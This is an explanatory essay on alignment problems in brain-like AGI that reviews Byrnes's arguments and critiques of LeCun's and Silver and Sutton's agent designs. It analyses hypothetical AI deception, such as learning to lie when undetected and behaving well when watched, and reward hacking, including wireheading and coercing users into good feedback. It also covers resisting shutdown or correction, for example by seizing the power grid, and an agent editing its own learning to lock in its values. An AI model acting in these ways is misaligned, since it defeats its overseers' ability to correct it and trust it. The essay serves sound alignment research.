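As an agent keeps learning, its concepts change as well as its situation. An ontological crisis happens when the agent has to rebuild part of its world-model on a new foundation, and something it values has no clear place in the new version. Byrnes gives the example of someone who wants to get into heaven and then stops believing that it exists.

His example for AI is an agent that wants to do what its human supervisor wants. At first it has a crude understanding of psychology and thinks of the supervisor as a rational agent with one set of goals. Later it learns that the supervisor has contradictory goals, wants different things in different moods, and has a brain made of neurons. "What my supervisor wants" could now mean what they ask for today, what they would ask for after a week's thought, or what they habitually pursue. These may never have differed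 in the agent's experience, so its past rewards don't determine which one should get the old value. This is the same as the lying problem, except that the agent had no separate features to learn about at the time.

Developers also can't know when a crisis will come. Byrnes imagines an AGI that has been scrupulously helpful for seven years and has earned more and more autonomy. Then it reads a philosophy book, becomes convinced that everything is conscious, and no longer values humans above rocks. The example is deliberately silly, but it illustrates why a good record may be weak evidence about an agent whose world-model is still changing.

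### When the parts of a concept come apart

A concept can also remain intact but become unclear in new situations. People want AGI to promote things like human flourishing, which Byrnes describes as fuzzy bundles of associations. In ordinary life, health, pleasure, friendship and freedom often occur together closely enough for "flourishing" to cover them all. An agent that can change the world a great deal will think of plans that promote some of these and destroy others. Byrnes uses the term "concept extrapolation" for the problem of how to apply a concept in such cases.

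His example is an unhappy religious fundamentalist whom an AI could talk out of their faith. Doing so might fit some of what we mean by "helpful" and conflict with the rest. Future technology could produce stranger cases that nobody has had to judge.

Byrnes thinks people underrate this problem because "flourishing" is partly just another word for "good". When someone asks whether people in an unfamiliar future would be flourishing, we imagine that future from several angles, notice how we feel about it, and answer yes if it seems good. We are consulting our own innate reactions, though we think we are applying a definition. The concept seems to generalize very well because we count whatever we end up approving of as flourishing.

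An AGI without human-like social instincts would have the concept of "flourishing" but not the reactions those instincts produce. When its associations with the concept conflict, Byrnes can imagine it forming a preference more or less at random, or disliking every option and doing nothing. It might also drop the old concept and form new ones that start with a value of zero, which would leave it indifferent to human welfare.

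Some readers object that today's chatbots judge odd scenarios quite sensibly. Byrnes replies that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so these scenarios aren't new to a chatbot in the way the modern world would have been new to an ancient Egyptian.

A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* raises a deeper objection, that innate reactions may not be what guides people on new moral questions. For most of history, few people objected to slavery, even though many saw slaves suffer every day. The commenter argues that moral progress owes a lot to culture and explicit reasoning, which an AI can also learn, and that people can come to feel the resulting conclusions strongly after enough thought. It is also unclear whether humans extrapolate well, since an ancient Egyptian would probably find our morality appalling. Byrnes conceded that he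 might have been thinking about the illusion "kinda wrong". He still maintains that moral movements draw on innate drives such as compassion, and notes that nobody campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves.

Researchers also disagree about how bad such a failure would be. Some expect human extinction, while others expect an AGI that makes philosophical mistakes or brings about a good future that could have been much better. Byrnes leans toward the first group but calls this view "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument underneath it".

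### Concepts that might stay sharp

Both problems would be smaller if an AGI's concepts stayed close to ours however much it learned. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which he discusses in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), gives a reason to expect this. According to the hypothesis, the world's structure makes some concepts more useful than others, because most details of a system make no difference far away from it. For example, the temperature of a cup of tea can affect things on the other side of the room, but the exact motion of every molecule in it has almost no effect there. Any capable mind should therefore find a use for the concept of temperature, and perhaps for concepts like trees and people too.

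If the hypothesis is right, many valued concepts would survive a change of world-model, much as the concept "tree" survived the discovery of atoms. The hypothesis helps less with the lying example, because telling a lie and getting caught may both be natural concepts, and the agent still has to attach value to the right one.

Another gap, according to Byrnes, is that an agent judging a new technology has to evaluate the world that would exist after people adopted it, and that world might have different natural abstractions from the present one. He raised this with Wentworth in 2022, but says they were partly talking past each other.

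Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, is associated with the search for concepts so sharp that no discovery could make them ambiguous. Developers would then make the AGI want one of them. Byrnes says this programme is "not obviously doomed", but he knows of no concept that would stay sharp in every future the AGI could bring about, be safe for a powerful agent to pursue single-mindedly, and be useful enough to help protect society from rogue AGIs. Copying a strawberry cell by cell may be a fairly sharp goal, but achieving it wouldn't provide that protection.

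### Is manipulation a real category?

Corrigibility, the disposition to let people correct an AI or switch it off, looks like a good candidate for a sharp concept. So does empowerment, which here means helping people achieve their own goals. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell argues that much of what people value comes from the pursuit of empowerment. As Byrnes reads him, an AGI would work out for itself what it means to be free of manipulation and then apply the idea to people. Byrnes doubts that the idea would fit people. An AGI that wants paperclips will resist any change to that goal because the change would mean fewer paperclips, whereas people are often still working out what they want and care about how that process goes.

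Byrnes's *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, from May 2026, argues that concepts such as empowerment and corrigibility are simple only for someone who believes in a kind of free will that doesn't exist. Suppose Bob deceives Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. We say that Bob manipulated Ahmed because we trace the act back to Bob's will and stop there, as if nothing had caused Bob's will. An AGI with an accurate model of people would see that all their desires have causes, and that its own remarks are among those causes. For that AGI, the distinction between advice and manipulation might then disappear.

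Byrnes reviewed the existing attempts to draw that line in other ways and found none adequate. One proposal is that an AI should avoid changing what people want, but even a plain fact can do that. Another is that it should give people information without caring what they conclude, but Byrnes thinks nobody can explain a difficult new idea without caring whether the listener understands it. A third is that it should respect people as agents who find clever ways to reach their goals, but someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might pursue them very cleverly.

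A commenter, evidently Wentworth, argues that a sharp concept must exist. A general intelligence solves problems by splitting them into subproblems, and the parts working on them must not overwrite one another's goals, or the whole system would fail. He concludes that any capable mind needs some form of corrigibility inside itself. Byrnes replies that human planning doesn't involve separate parts of this kind. Someone drying a sweater for a party still has the party in mind, so they don't shrink the sweater on high heat. Wentworth answers that people lose sight of the larger goal all the time. His argument gives some reason to think that a sharp concept exists but, as he admits, doesn't show what the concept is.

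People help each other while believing in free will, and Byrnes considers whether an AGI could do the same. He compares this belief to the illusion that the moon follows him when he walks at night. He could believe the illusion and still calculate lunar orbits correctly at work, but he wouldn't use it in the calculation. If an AGI plans using an accurate model of people, its intuitive idea of manipulation may have just as little influence on what it does. He adds that people who become skilled at influencing others seldom call it manipulation, and usually call it inspiration or good advice.

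## Why both too much and too little learning are dangerous

Byrnes thinks it would be a disaster to train a value function until it predicts reward perfectly, even if more experience can correct bad valuations. In *The technical alignment problem* he describes a Catch-22. If an agent's value function predicted reward perfectly, the agent would place an extremely high value on hacking into its own Steering Subsystem and turning the reward up to the maximum, and it would do so. But if the value function doesn't predict reward perfectly, the agent is by definition misaligned with its reward function.

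### Seizing the reward signal

Researchers call this kind of hacking wireheading, after the idea of running current through a wire in the brain's reward circuits. In the classic experiment, a rat could switch on the current by pressing a lever. It would press the lever over and over, even for 24 hours, without eating, drinking or resting, until it collapsed.

Byrnes distinguishes two strengths of the desire to wirehead. An agent with a weak desire wants a higher reward signal if nothing else is at stake, while an agent with a strong desire would do anything to get one. He roughly equates the desire to wirehead with the human wish to feel good, which almost everyone has, though almost everyone also cares at least a little about other things.

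He expects brain-like AGI to have the weak desire by default and probably not the strong one. He argues that avoiding the strong one is easy because credit assignment only has to give value to something other than reward once. This guarantees that the agent values something besides reward, but the agent could still care slightly about its work and far more about its reward signal.

The weak desire for the reward signal itself is much harder to avoid, because valuing that signal is consistent with any history of rewards. Byrnes vaguely imagines developers finding the concept of reward inside the world-model and disconnecting it from the Thought Assessors.

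A weak desire could also become strong very quickly. Suppose an agent's ordinary tasks bring rewards of up to 1, and one day it briefly sets its reward signal to 1,000 to see what happens. The prediction error is about 1,000, so with a learning rate of 0.5, the value it assigns to doing this again jumps to about 500, far above the value of anything else it does.

The danger from a wireheading agent comes before it wireheads, while it is still deciding what to do. Byrnes thinks it is partly right to picture an agent that is already wireheading as useless but harmless, like a person in a drug haze, because valence guides planning and an agent whose valence is stuck at a high level can't plan. But if the agent thinks ahead before it starts, it will realise that people are going to notice, shut it down and fix the fault. Suppose it can give itself a reward of 1,000 per second. It will collect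 3.6 million if people stop it after an hour, but about 32 billion if it can keep them away for a year. The agent therefore has a strong reason to take control of its surroundings or the power grid first, or to build a second AI to guard it.

### Updates that improve predictions and make the agent worse

Byrnes resolves the Catch-22 by judging each update to the value function by whether it brings the agent closer to what its designers intended. Suppose an update gives more value to the thought "I will secretly hack into my own Steering Subsystem". The update improves inner alignment because it makes the agent's predictions more accurate, but the designers should still want to prevent it. They need a value function that is accurate about most plans but greatly underestimates the reward from this one.

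Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* extends this idea from wireheading to alignment failures in general. A brain-like agent never stops learning facts, and reward keeps shaping, or "sculpting", its desires.

Learning sculpts an agent's desires toward whatever the reward function rewards, including its loopholes. If human feedback is part of the reward, an agent could get good feedback by kidnapping people's families. Byrnes calls too much of this learning over-sculpting, and it leads to specification gaming. If learning stops too soon, the agent keeps desires that match neither the reward function nor the designers' wishes. Byrnes calls this under-sculpting, and it leads to goal misgeneralization.

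Developers can't easily write a reward function without loopholes. One program learned to survive forever in Tetris by pausing the game. Byrnes argues that there is no principled way to distinguish such exploits from the clever solutions people want from AI, since both satisfy the stated goal in a way nobody had thought of. Today developers who find a loophole switch the agent off, change the reward function and start again. That will stop working once an agent can foresee the change and plan around it, for example by hiding what it wants.

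The two failures also differ in how easy they are to foresee. Developers can study a reward function and ask which strategies would score highly, although they will miss strategies that depend on technology nobody has invented yet. An agent with half-shaped desires is harder to predict, because its desires depend on what it happened to learn first, and perhaps even on the random starting values in its network. Byrnes considers this unpredictability a minor problem compared with the trouble such an agent would have extending fuzzy concepts to new situations.

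A commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that an agent can have both problems at once, and the example of the lying agent supports this. The two names can therefore mislead, because they suggest that a safe amount of learning lies in between.

### An agent that learns it can get away with lying

That agent's developers caught every lie and deducted 1 unit of reward each time. The agent ended up with a weight of −0.5 on "lied" and −0.5 on "was caught". Now suppose the developers start to miss some of its lies and deduct nothing for those. In each round below, the agent tells one lie that the developers miss and then one that they catch. The learning rate is still 0.25.

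The first undetected lie has a predicted value of −0.5 and brings a reward of 0, so the error is +0.5 and the weight on "lied" rises to −0.375. The weight on "was caught" doesn't change, because nobody caught the agent. The next lie is caught, with a predicted value of −0.875 and a reward of −1, so each weight falls by about 0.03. The last column shows the value of an undetected lie that would also bring a reward of 0.3 in some other way.

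| Rounds | Weight of "lied" | Weight of "was caught" | Value of the undetected lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| 1 | −0.41 | −0.53 | −0.11 |
| 5 | −0.24 | −0.69 | +0.06 |
| 10 | −0.13 | −0.82 | +0.17 |
| 20 | −0.04 | −0.94 | +0.26 |

The weights move toward 0 and −1. If they reached those values, the agent would predict its rewards perfectly and wouldn't mind lying at all, only getting caught. It would have refused this lie at the start, but would tell it after five rounds. By then it has both of Byrnes's problems, because its predictions are still inaccurate and it has already learned to exploit the gap in the developers' checks.

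An agent that starts with the right values can still lose them in training. Suppose it begins with the weights the developers wanted, −1 on "lied" and 0 on "was caught". It would refuse even an undetected lie that brought a reward of 0.7. After two rounds of the same training, the weight on "lied" has risen to −0.69, which is just enough for the agent to tell that lie. After ten rounds the weight is −0.27. The developers would have done better to stop the updates at the beginning.

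### Stopping the updates early

The simplest remedy is to set the learning rate for desires to zero after a certain time. The agent would keep learning facts and making plans, so its behaviour could still change a lot. Byrnes wants to visit Paris but never has, which shows that a desire can exist for years before it affects what someone does. He thinks an agent with frozen desires could still be very capable. It might lose some skill, because habits depend on updates to desires, but developers could let it form new desires if these were too weak to outweigh the important ones.

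Early stopping is a standard technique in machine learning because the first updates usually capture a simple, real pattern in the data, and later ones start to fit the noise. If the developers' intention were like the simple pattern and the loopholes in the reward function were like the noise, stopping at the right time would leave the agent with the right goal.

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) describes how something like this might happen. A system first learns to predict the world from a large amount of data, without any feedback on what people want. Because people are part of that world, Wentworth gave a 70% chance that the system would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. He later said he was more confident that it would represent the things people care about, such as trees and other people, than that it would represent human values themselves.

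Developers then train the system on feedback. The feedback is only a rough proxy for what people want, but the system already has a model of human values that predicts the feedback fairly well, so it may use that model. This works only if the feedback is good enough to point to human values, yet too noisy for the system to work out exactly how the developers produce it. Wentworth warned that feedback meeting both conditions may not exist. He gave this step only a 10–20% chance of success even if the system did represent human values simply, and he gave the whole route about a 10% chance. He most expected it to fail through deception, because developers would try many training methods and keep the systems that seemed to behave well, which selects for systems that are good at *seeming* to behave well.

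Byrnes expects an agent to learn to avoid getting caught before it learns to be honest, and he thinks even the first update could teach it the wrong thing.

Early stopping can only pick from the values that an agent passes through during training, so whether it works depends on the order of learning. The lying agent needs a weight below −0.7 on "lied" to refuse an undetected lie worth 0.7. If both weights start at zero, the weight on "lied" never falls below −0.5, so there is no right time to stop. If the agent has already learned to dislike getting caught, as Byrnes expects, the weight gets no lower than −0.2. But if lying is twice as prominent in the agent's thoughts as getting caught, lying contributes −0.8 by the end of the period when the developers catch every lie, and stopping then would produce an honest agent.

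Early stopping could therefore work for some values and fail for others, and developers would have to know in advance which values their agent learns first. Even Wentworth's optimistic case depends on a window that he isn't sure exists. Byrnes prefers to block only certain updates, for example by designing rewards that pause learning in particular situations, or by inserting a value by hand and preventing any other from becoming as strong.

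### When the agent stops its own learning

The weights in the table drift only because the agent keeps lying. An agent that really valued honesty would rarely lie, so it would have few chances to learn that undetected lies go unpunished.

An agent that understands its own learning could deliberately avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Byrnes, for example, has never smoked because he doesn't want to get addicted. He calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses the term "exploration hacking" for something similar, but Byrnes finds that name too negative, since the behaviour can be good or bad.

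A machine could also control its own learning more directly. It could break into its own software and change the learning rates, or build a successor with the same desires and different learning code. It could set up a checkpoint to inspect each update before it takes effect and cancel the ones it doesn't like. People have nothing comparable, because brain surgery is much harder than editing code.

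Most goals give an agent a reason to resist having them changed. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2016, explains why with the example of a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want people to die, and he knows that more people will die if he takes the pill, so he refuses it. The argument doesn't depend on the goal being a good one. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible would refuse any change that made it want something else, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

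An agent that wants to keep its goal may not be able to. According to Arbital, a less advanced agent may not know which changes to itself would preserve its goal, so it might make a mistake or be too cautious to change itself at all.

Byrnes accepts that agents have a strong default tendency to resist changes to their desires, especially if they care about the distant future. For example, someone leading a years-long campaign for nuclear disarmament would turn down a drug that left them blissfully content with the world as it is. But Byrnes doesn't think this resistance is inevitable, because an agent can have other desires that lead it to accept a change or even seek one out. People are often happy with how their desires have changed over the decades and think of themselves as older and wiser, though he admits a cynic would call this a rationalization, since people have no choice about growing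 older.

One commenter doubts that the human case tells us much about a machine far more intelligent than any person. The commenter argues that most people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them from change, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, tried and failed to design a stable set of motives without an incentive to protect goals in this way. The objection seems right about the most single-minded agents. Byrnes's example shows that intelligent agents *can* welcome changes to their desires, but it is weak evidence of how common such agents would be.

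Self-protection can help or harm the developers, depending on what the agent values when it starts blocking updates. If the honest agent, with its weight of −1 on "lied", blocks them, it keeps the value its developers wanted even if they later miss some of its lies. If the agent in the table blocks them after ten rounds, it will go on telling any undetected lie worth more than 0.13, and better training may no longer change its values. Such an agent also has a reason to behave well whenever its developers are watching, so that they see nothing to correct.

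Developers therefore face what Byrnes calls a "terrifying handoff" between two reasons for thinking the agent is safe. Early in training, its values are bad, but it isn't competent enough to interfere with the updates. Later it is competent enough, so safety depends on whether it has come to want people to be able to correct it. If it becomes competent before it wants this, it can lock in whatever it values at the time. Byrnes doesn't think developers can realistically make interference impossible for a highly intelligent agent.

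### Predictions that keep themselves going

Learning can also stall without anyone intending it. Someone with a phobia of dogs may meet hundreds of friendly ones and still be afraid. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander calls this a trapped prior, an expectation so strong that ordinary evidence can't shift it.

He starts from the idea that the brain mixes what it senses with what it expects:

felt danger = w × expected danger + (1 − w) × actual danger

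Here w is the weight on expectation, between 0 and 1. Suppose a woman expects a danger of 10 from a dog whose actual danger is 0, and w is 0.9. She feels a danger of 9 when she meets it. If she moves her expectation halfway toward what she felt, it falls only to 9.5, and after ten such meetings it is still about 6. With w = 0, it would be about 0.01. If she also learns a tenth as fast from meetings that feel less dangerous than she expected, her expectation after ten meetings is still 9.5.

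In this formula, the fear always shrinks a little unless w is exactly 1. Byrnes's defer-to-predictor mode works like the case where w is 1. The thought of a spider sets off alarm. Nothing in the Steering Subsystem registers that garden spiders are harmless, so no error corrects the alarm, and the fear could survive thousands of encounters.

Alexander suggests that a good experience can even make the fear worse. Someone locked in a room with a calm Rottweiler may panic the whole time, and the panic becomes another bad experience with dogs. He says this is why therapists begin with pictures of dogs, and that forcing patients to face the worst at once didn't really work. But David Burns lost his fear of heights by standing on a twelve-foot ladder, so facing the worst at once must sometimes work.

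Experiments on pain have found a milder version of this loop. *Hacking the Predictive Mind* describes one in which people learned to associate some shapes with pictures of a high thermometer reading and others with a low one. Researchers then applied the same heat to their skin after every shape, but people's expectations and the pain they felt reinforced each other.

In *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies*, Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues (2026) showed 111 people, without training them first, sets of ten dots that supposedly recorded how earlier participants had rated the same experience. The dots were random. The participants then felt heat of 48, 49 or 50 °C on the forearm, watched someone else in pain, or rotated objects in their minds. At the same temperature, people reported more pain after seeing dots showing high ratings than after seeing dots showing low ones.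 The effect shrank only modestly over three days and as many as 72 trials, although a simple learner would have learned that the dots didn't predict the experience. People learned more from experiences that agreed with the dots than from ones that didn't.

Other evidence suggests that people correct such expectations to some extent. *Dynamic learning of the meaning of information changes pain perception* (2025) found that people's pain ratings best fit a model in which they kept revising what a cue meant based on the heat they received, even though the researchers had told them the cue was always truthful. These studies show that expectations can slow learning considerably, but a complete block like the one in Byrnes's spider example would be a much stronger effect.

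Avoidance can also keep a bad valuation from being corrected. *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* (Vervliet and Indekeu, 2015) reports that when avoiding something takes little effort, people may keep avoiding it even after training has reduced their fear. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* (2024) notes that such training also works less well if people can avoid the feared outcome during the training. In its own experiment, however, rats that had practised avoidance beforehand lost their fear as readily as other rats. Avoidance seems to prevent correction mainly while it continues, so developers might still be able to correct an agent's mistaken fear if they can put the agent in the situation it has been avoiding.

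## Two published designs: LeCun's critic and Silver and Sutton's learned reward

Two proposals by prominent AI researchers describe agents like the one that worries Byrnes. Yann LeCun's design fixes the reward function in advance and trains a critic to predict it. David Silver and Richard Sutton would instead have the reward function learn from the agent's users.

### LeCun's two costs

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that tries to keep its discomfort low. Discomfort is a single number that works like reward with the sign reversed, and two modules produce it. The intrinsic cost is hardwired and scores a state of the world for things like pain, hunger and danger. The trainable critic predicts how high the intrinsic cost will be later. The total cost of a state s is the sum of the two:

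C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

Each module is in turn a weighted sum of simpler terms:

IC(s) = u₁ × IC₁(s) + u₂ × IC₂(s) + …

TC(s) = v₁ × TC₁(s) + v₂ × TC₂(s) + …

In a household robot, IC₁ might respond to a low battery and IC₂ to a nearby person in pain. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights u and v to suit the task.

To plan, the agent proposes a series of actions, uses its world-model to predict the resulting states, and adds up the cost of those states. It revises the plan until the total is low, carries out the first action or the first few, and then plans again.

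The critic learns from a memory that stores each state with its time and its intrinsic cost. In the simplest version, the critic retrieves an old state along with the intrinsic cost from some later moment, and adjusts itself to shrink the squared difference:

loss = (IC of the later state − TC of the earlier state)²

Suppose the robot's battery was low at noon and flat an hour later, when the intrinsic cost was 8. If the critic had predicted 2 at noon, the loss is (8 − 2)² = 36, and training raises the critic's estimate for similar states. LeCun adds that a more complex critic could predict a discounted total of later costs, as in ordinary TD learning.

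The memory can also hold states the agent has only imagined, because the hardwired cost can score a predicted state as easily as a real one. This weakens Byrnes's premise that only experienced reward changes what an agent values. LeCun's agent could imagine taking a drug it has never tried, score the predicted result with the hardwired cost, and train its critic on that score. What it values would then depend less on what it has tried and more on how accurately it imagines.

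### Why freezing the cost doesn't fix the critic

LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside interference may change the intrinsic cost. Otherwise, he expects the agent's behaviour to collapse or drift in bad directions. For example, an agent that could retrain its own sense of discomfort might learn to be comfortable in whatever state it was in.

The critic can't be frozen in the same way, because it has to learn which states lead to which outcomes. Even with a perfect intrinsic cost, it would learn only from states that the agent had visited or imagined, and it could be wrong about any other state.

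A frozen cost also depends on parts that aren't frozen, because it scores the agent's internal summary of the world, which the perception module and the world-model produce. LeCun wants the world-model to leave out details that are hard to predict, such as the exact movement of leaves on a tree. If the small changes in facial expression that reveal distress are also hard to predict, the summary may omit them, and a hardwired term for empathy would have nothing to respond to. LeCun offers a partial remedy, which is to train the world-model to predict specific variables that engineers know to be important.

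### Where a wrong objective can enter

The hardwired terms themselves may be wrong. LeCun suggests that a robot could find praise from people rewarding, but a term for praise responds to flattery and coerced thanks as well as to gratitude. Because the intrinsic cost is immutable, such a mistake lasts for the agent's lifetime.

The critic can also mislead the agent about the part of a plan that the agent doesn't simulate. For example, a robot might have two ways to do a job that takes 100 steps. The familiar way has a cost of 1 per step, which the critic estimates correctly. The unfamiliar way has a cost of 1.1 per step, but the critic's estimate is 0.88, which is 20% too low. The robot scores each plan by adding the hardwired cost of the first steps, which it simulates, to the critic's estimate for the rest, and it chooses the plan with the lower score.

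| Steps simulated | Critic's share of the familiar plan's score | Familiar plan's score | Unfamiliar plan's score | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10% | 100 | 107.8 | Familiar |
| 60 | 40% | 100 | 101.2 | Familiar |
| 50 | 50% | 100 | 99.0 | Unfamiliar |
| 10 | 90% | 100 | 90.2 | Unfamiliar |

The critic's error is the same in every row, but it changes the robot's choice only when the robot simulates fewer than 55 steps. Engineers will be tempted to keep simulations short because running the world-model takes a lot of computation. Reducing that computation is one of the two purposes LeCun gives for the critic.

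The table uses the critic only at the end of the plan, as planners usually do, but LeCun's formula adds the critic's estimate at every simulated step. If discomfort is steady and the critic predicts it for a single later moment, the critic contributes half of the total, however far ahead the agent looks.

The configurator's weights are another weak point. Suppose a guardrail term adds 50 to the cost whenever the robot holds a knife near a person. With a weight of 1, the robot chooses a plan that breaks this rule over a safe plan only if the plan's other costs are more than 50 lower. If the configurator reduces the weight to 0.1, a difference of more than 5 is enough, so the guardrail is ten times weaker even though the frozen term is unchanged.

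LeCun warns that complex adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the agent's basic drives, including any safety guardrails, hard to control. He would therefore adjust the hardwired terms only through simple weights and allow more complex changes to the critic. But a simple weight is enough to cause the problem with the knife. He also leaves open how the configurator would learn to divide a task into subgoals, and calls it the most mysterious part of the design.

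Even with fixed weights, a guardrail in this design discourages violations but does not rule them out. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints among the things that raise the intrinsic cost. The planner could therefore still choose a plan that added 50 for the knife if it saved 60 elsewhere. To forbid violations outright, it would have to reject such plans whatever their score.

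The configurator can also point the critic at a subgoal, such as getting a nut onto a screw. The critic then measures progress on the subgoal instead of predicting discomfort, and making progress can conflict with avoiding discomfort. Similarly, when LeCun's agent plans at several levels, the higher level gives the lower level a target state, and the lower level's cost measures how far the predicted state is from it. A planner that only has to reach a given state doesn't need a critic to forecast distant discomfort, but it can still go wrong if the target is badly chosen. For example, a robot whose target is a clear floor might throw away its owner's papers.

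### Byrnes's two generalization problems

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Byrnes asks what code would go into the intrinsic cost. LeCun's paper has only a few phrases about kindness, such as a low cost for perceiving joy in people nearby, so Byrnes had to guess at the details. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame on five questions, including whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. A neural network learns to predict the ratings. Engineers then freeze the network and install it in the intrinsic cost.

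The frozen network now has to generalize from ratings of some early footage to everything the robot will ever see, and the critic has to generalize from past costs to untried plans. Byrnes links the network's problem to outer alignment and the critic's to inner alignment.

The critic and the frozen network can each fail while the other works. Byrnes imagines a robot that enjoys films of happy people, starts making its own, and finds that certain strange textures lower its cost even further. Its critic predicts the cost correctly, but the frozen network gives the strange films too low a cost. Another robot might build a machine that makes everyone miserable, because its critic wrongly predicted that people would love it. The frozen network would register the misery only after the machine was running. More training would improve the second robot's critic, but it would make the first robot better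 at producing strange films.

A commenter objected that the intrinsic cost would read the agent's internal variables, as LeCun's paper describes, and not raw video. Byrnes accepted that this might make the frozen network's task easier but thought it would make the ratings harder to collect. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right rating depends on which of the two the robot is thinking about, and people can't easily tell that from its internal variables. Those variables also change as the world-model learns, and Byrnes didn't see how a frozen module could keep reading them correctly.

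Byrnes also worries about the drives that LeCun describes more clearly. A robot that dislikes a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply in case people decline to recharge it, and a curious robot has a reason to get away from people who give it dull work. Engineers can't simply remove these drives, since curiosity may be necessary for learning. Useful goals cause the same trouble, because a robot that wants to design a better solar cell has a reason to avoid being switched off.

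Byrnes anticipates a possible defense of LeCun's paper, that it is an early vision in which every part is sketchy. He compares the paper to a plan for engineering a new intelligent species that devotes a few sentences to whether the species will care about people. He thinks researchers should stop and solve that problem first, because otherwise they may learn to build capable machines before they learn how to make them kind.

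His specific examples depend on a design that LeCun never wrote down, so they show only what could go wrong. The distinction between the two problems depends less on that design. If engineers wrote the kindness terms by hand instead of training a network, they would have to define kindness in code, and the critic would still have to generalize.

### A failure to converge and a proposed repair

Another commenter on Byrnes's critique adds that the critic may never become a good predictor, and that the actor may learn to pursue something other than what the critic favours. The actor in the CoinRun experiment did the latter when it walked past the point its own critic rated highest.

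LeCun's planner is less prone to the actor's failure because it searches directly for plans with a low cost. But his agent also has a fast mode, in which a policy reacts without using the world-model or the cost. The policy learns by copying earlier plans, so it can copy a plan that was based on the critic's mistake and keep repeating it. The commenter's point therefore applies mainly to the fast mode.

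Roman Leventov, who commented on a draft of the critique, proposed changes to LeCun's design, including a module called the Altruism Controller. It would track how much of a plan's appeal comes from social terms and how much from terms such as power and resources. Social terms would usually contribute a lot to the appeal of a plan for the whole day, but little to that of a hand movement. If the appeal of a day's plan suddenly depended almost entirely on gaining resources, the controller would make the agent reconsider at a higher level or reconfigure itself.

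Leventov concedes that the controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it. Another weakness is that the controller checks only which terms make a plan attractive, not whether those terms are right. The robot with the strange films would pass easily, since nearly all of the films' appeal comes from the social terms.

Leventov also suggested adding critics that judge whether a plan meets human standards in ethics, science and philosophy. Byrnes replied that even if only one person's opinion of those standards counted, he would have no idea what code to write. To deal with the frozen module's changing inputs, Leventov would slow changes to the world-model, so that its most abstract concepts changed little over any five-year period and people could keep up. That would help with oversight, but it seems a severe limit on an agent that is supposed to make scientific discoveries. Leventov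 thinks his version would need an enormous amount of new science. More immediately, he sees it as practice for researchers who will have to find the flaws in alignment proposals written by AI.

### A reward function that learns from its user

LeCun's paper has a section headed "Reward is not enough", in answer to *Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by Silver, Sutton and two colleagues. LeCun argues that reward is a single number and carries little information, so an agent should learn mostly by predicting the world. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives reward a much larger role. Silver and Sutton expect future agents to become superhuman by learning from their own experience over months or years, whereas today's language models learn mostly from human data.

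Silver and Sutton want the rewards to be grounded, meaning that they measure what an action led to. For example, someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty gives a grounded reward, but an expert who approves the recipe without baking it doesn't. An agent trained on the expert's approval can't discover recipes that the expert fails to appreciate.

No single measurement would suit an agent that is supposed to do whatever its user asks. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest that a neural network could produce the reward, using the agent's interactions with both the user and the world. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might use exam results. The user's satisfaction then adjusts the network, which gives the scheme two levels:

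- Upper level: adjust the reward network to increase the user's satisfaction.
- Lower level: choose actions that increase the reward network's output.

A small amount of feedback at the upper level could then guide a large amount of learning at the lower one.

For example, a fitness agent's reward might be a × (thousands of steps) + b × (hours of sleep). At first a is 1 and b is 0, so the agent wakes its user at 4 a.m. to walk. The user complains, and the network raises b to 3.

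| What the agent does | Steps | Hours of sleep | Reward at first | Reward after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wakes the user at 4 a.m. to walk | 20,000 | 5 | 20 | 35 |
| Suggests an evening walk | 12,000 | 8 | 12 | 36 |
| Attaches the step tracker to a paint shaker | 100,000 | 8 | 100 | 124 |

The complaint makes the evening walk more rewarding than the early one, as intended. Changing the weights doesn't solve the paint shaker problem from Byrnes's critique, because the evening walk can be more rewarding than the shaker only if a is negative. The agent would then get more reward if its user didn't walk at all.

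### Byrnes's objections

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes makes this point about the whole scheme by imagining a network that chooses among combinations of 100 signals, such as company profits or the user's weight. He argues that every combination leads a powerful agent to do something terrible, and he calls the set of combinations "a 100-dimensional snake pit" because the user can only choose among bad options.

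This may be unfair to Silver and Sutton, whose network could take in much more than a few readings. Given camera images, it could learn to recognise a paint shaker. But the agent would then gain by faking the images, so more inputs make cheating harder without removing the incentive.

In a footnote, Silver and Sutton suggest that the user's feedback could also be seen as the agent's single overall reward, with the network as a means of earning it. Byrnes doubts that this is exactly the same scheme. In any case, he says, the agent could get more reward by forcing the user to give good feedback, or by changing the user into someone who gives it willingly.

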